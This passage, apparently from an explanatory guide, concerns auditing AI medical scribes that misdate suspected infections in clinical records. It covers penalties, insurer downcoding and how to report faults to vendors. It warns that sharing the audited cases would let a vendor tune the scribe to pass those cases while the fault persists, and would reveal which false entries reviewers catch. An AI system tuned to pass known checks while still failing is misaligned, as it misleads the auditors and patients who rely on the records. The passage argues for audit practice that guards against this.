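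6. Hear the reply, then decide on penalties. The hospital and the vendor get the evidence and a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to answer it. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides. As with the English ambulance trust that rounded its times, suspicious data can have an innocent cause.

Some insurers penalise clinics before investigating. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 Cigna began automatically lowering many high-level visit claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported them. The American Hospital Association objects that these programmes often cut payments without anyone reading the record, and that insurers often reverse the cuts on appeal. Broad cuts also affect clinics that have never used an AI scribe. Dai and colleagues suggest that regulators make the criteria public and open to appeal, and that audits focus on unjustified codes without penalising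 complete notes.

### What to tell the developers

Trilliant Health argues that developers should tune a model whenever its codes don't match the documentation. To do that, developers need to know what went wrong, but giving them a list of the audited cases is the wrong way to tell them.

If the auditor sends the vendor the group's 11 confirmed false passes, an engineer could adjust the scribe to handle all 11 correctly while it still misdates infections in most of the estimated 220. The vendor would also learn which false entries reviewers notice.

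A description of the general fault is more useful to the vendor than the individual charts and the reviewers' verdicts on them. For example, the auditor could report that the AI scribe dates a suspected infection from the doctor's first remark and ignores the triage nurse's earlier note. The vendor can then reproduce the fault in its own scripted visits, find the cause and fix it for every patient. The report should include the product version, the circumstances in which the fault appears and roughly how common it is, but leave out the charts and verdicts.

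Doctors need the list of cases to correct those patients' records, but the list should stay inside the hospital. A vendor that faces a penalty is also entitled to see the evidence against it. Its lawyers or an independent expert can examine the charts under an agreement not to share them with the vendor's engineers, and the auditor should never use those charts as test cases again. Other hospitals with the same product should also receive the description of the fault, since their scribes probably make the same mistake.
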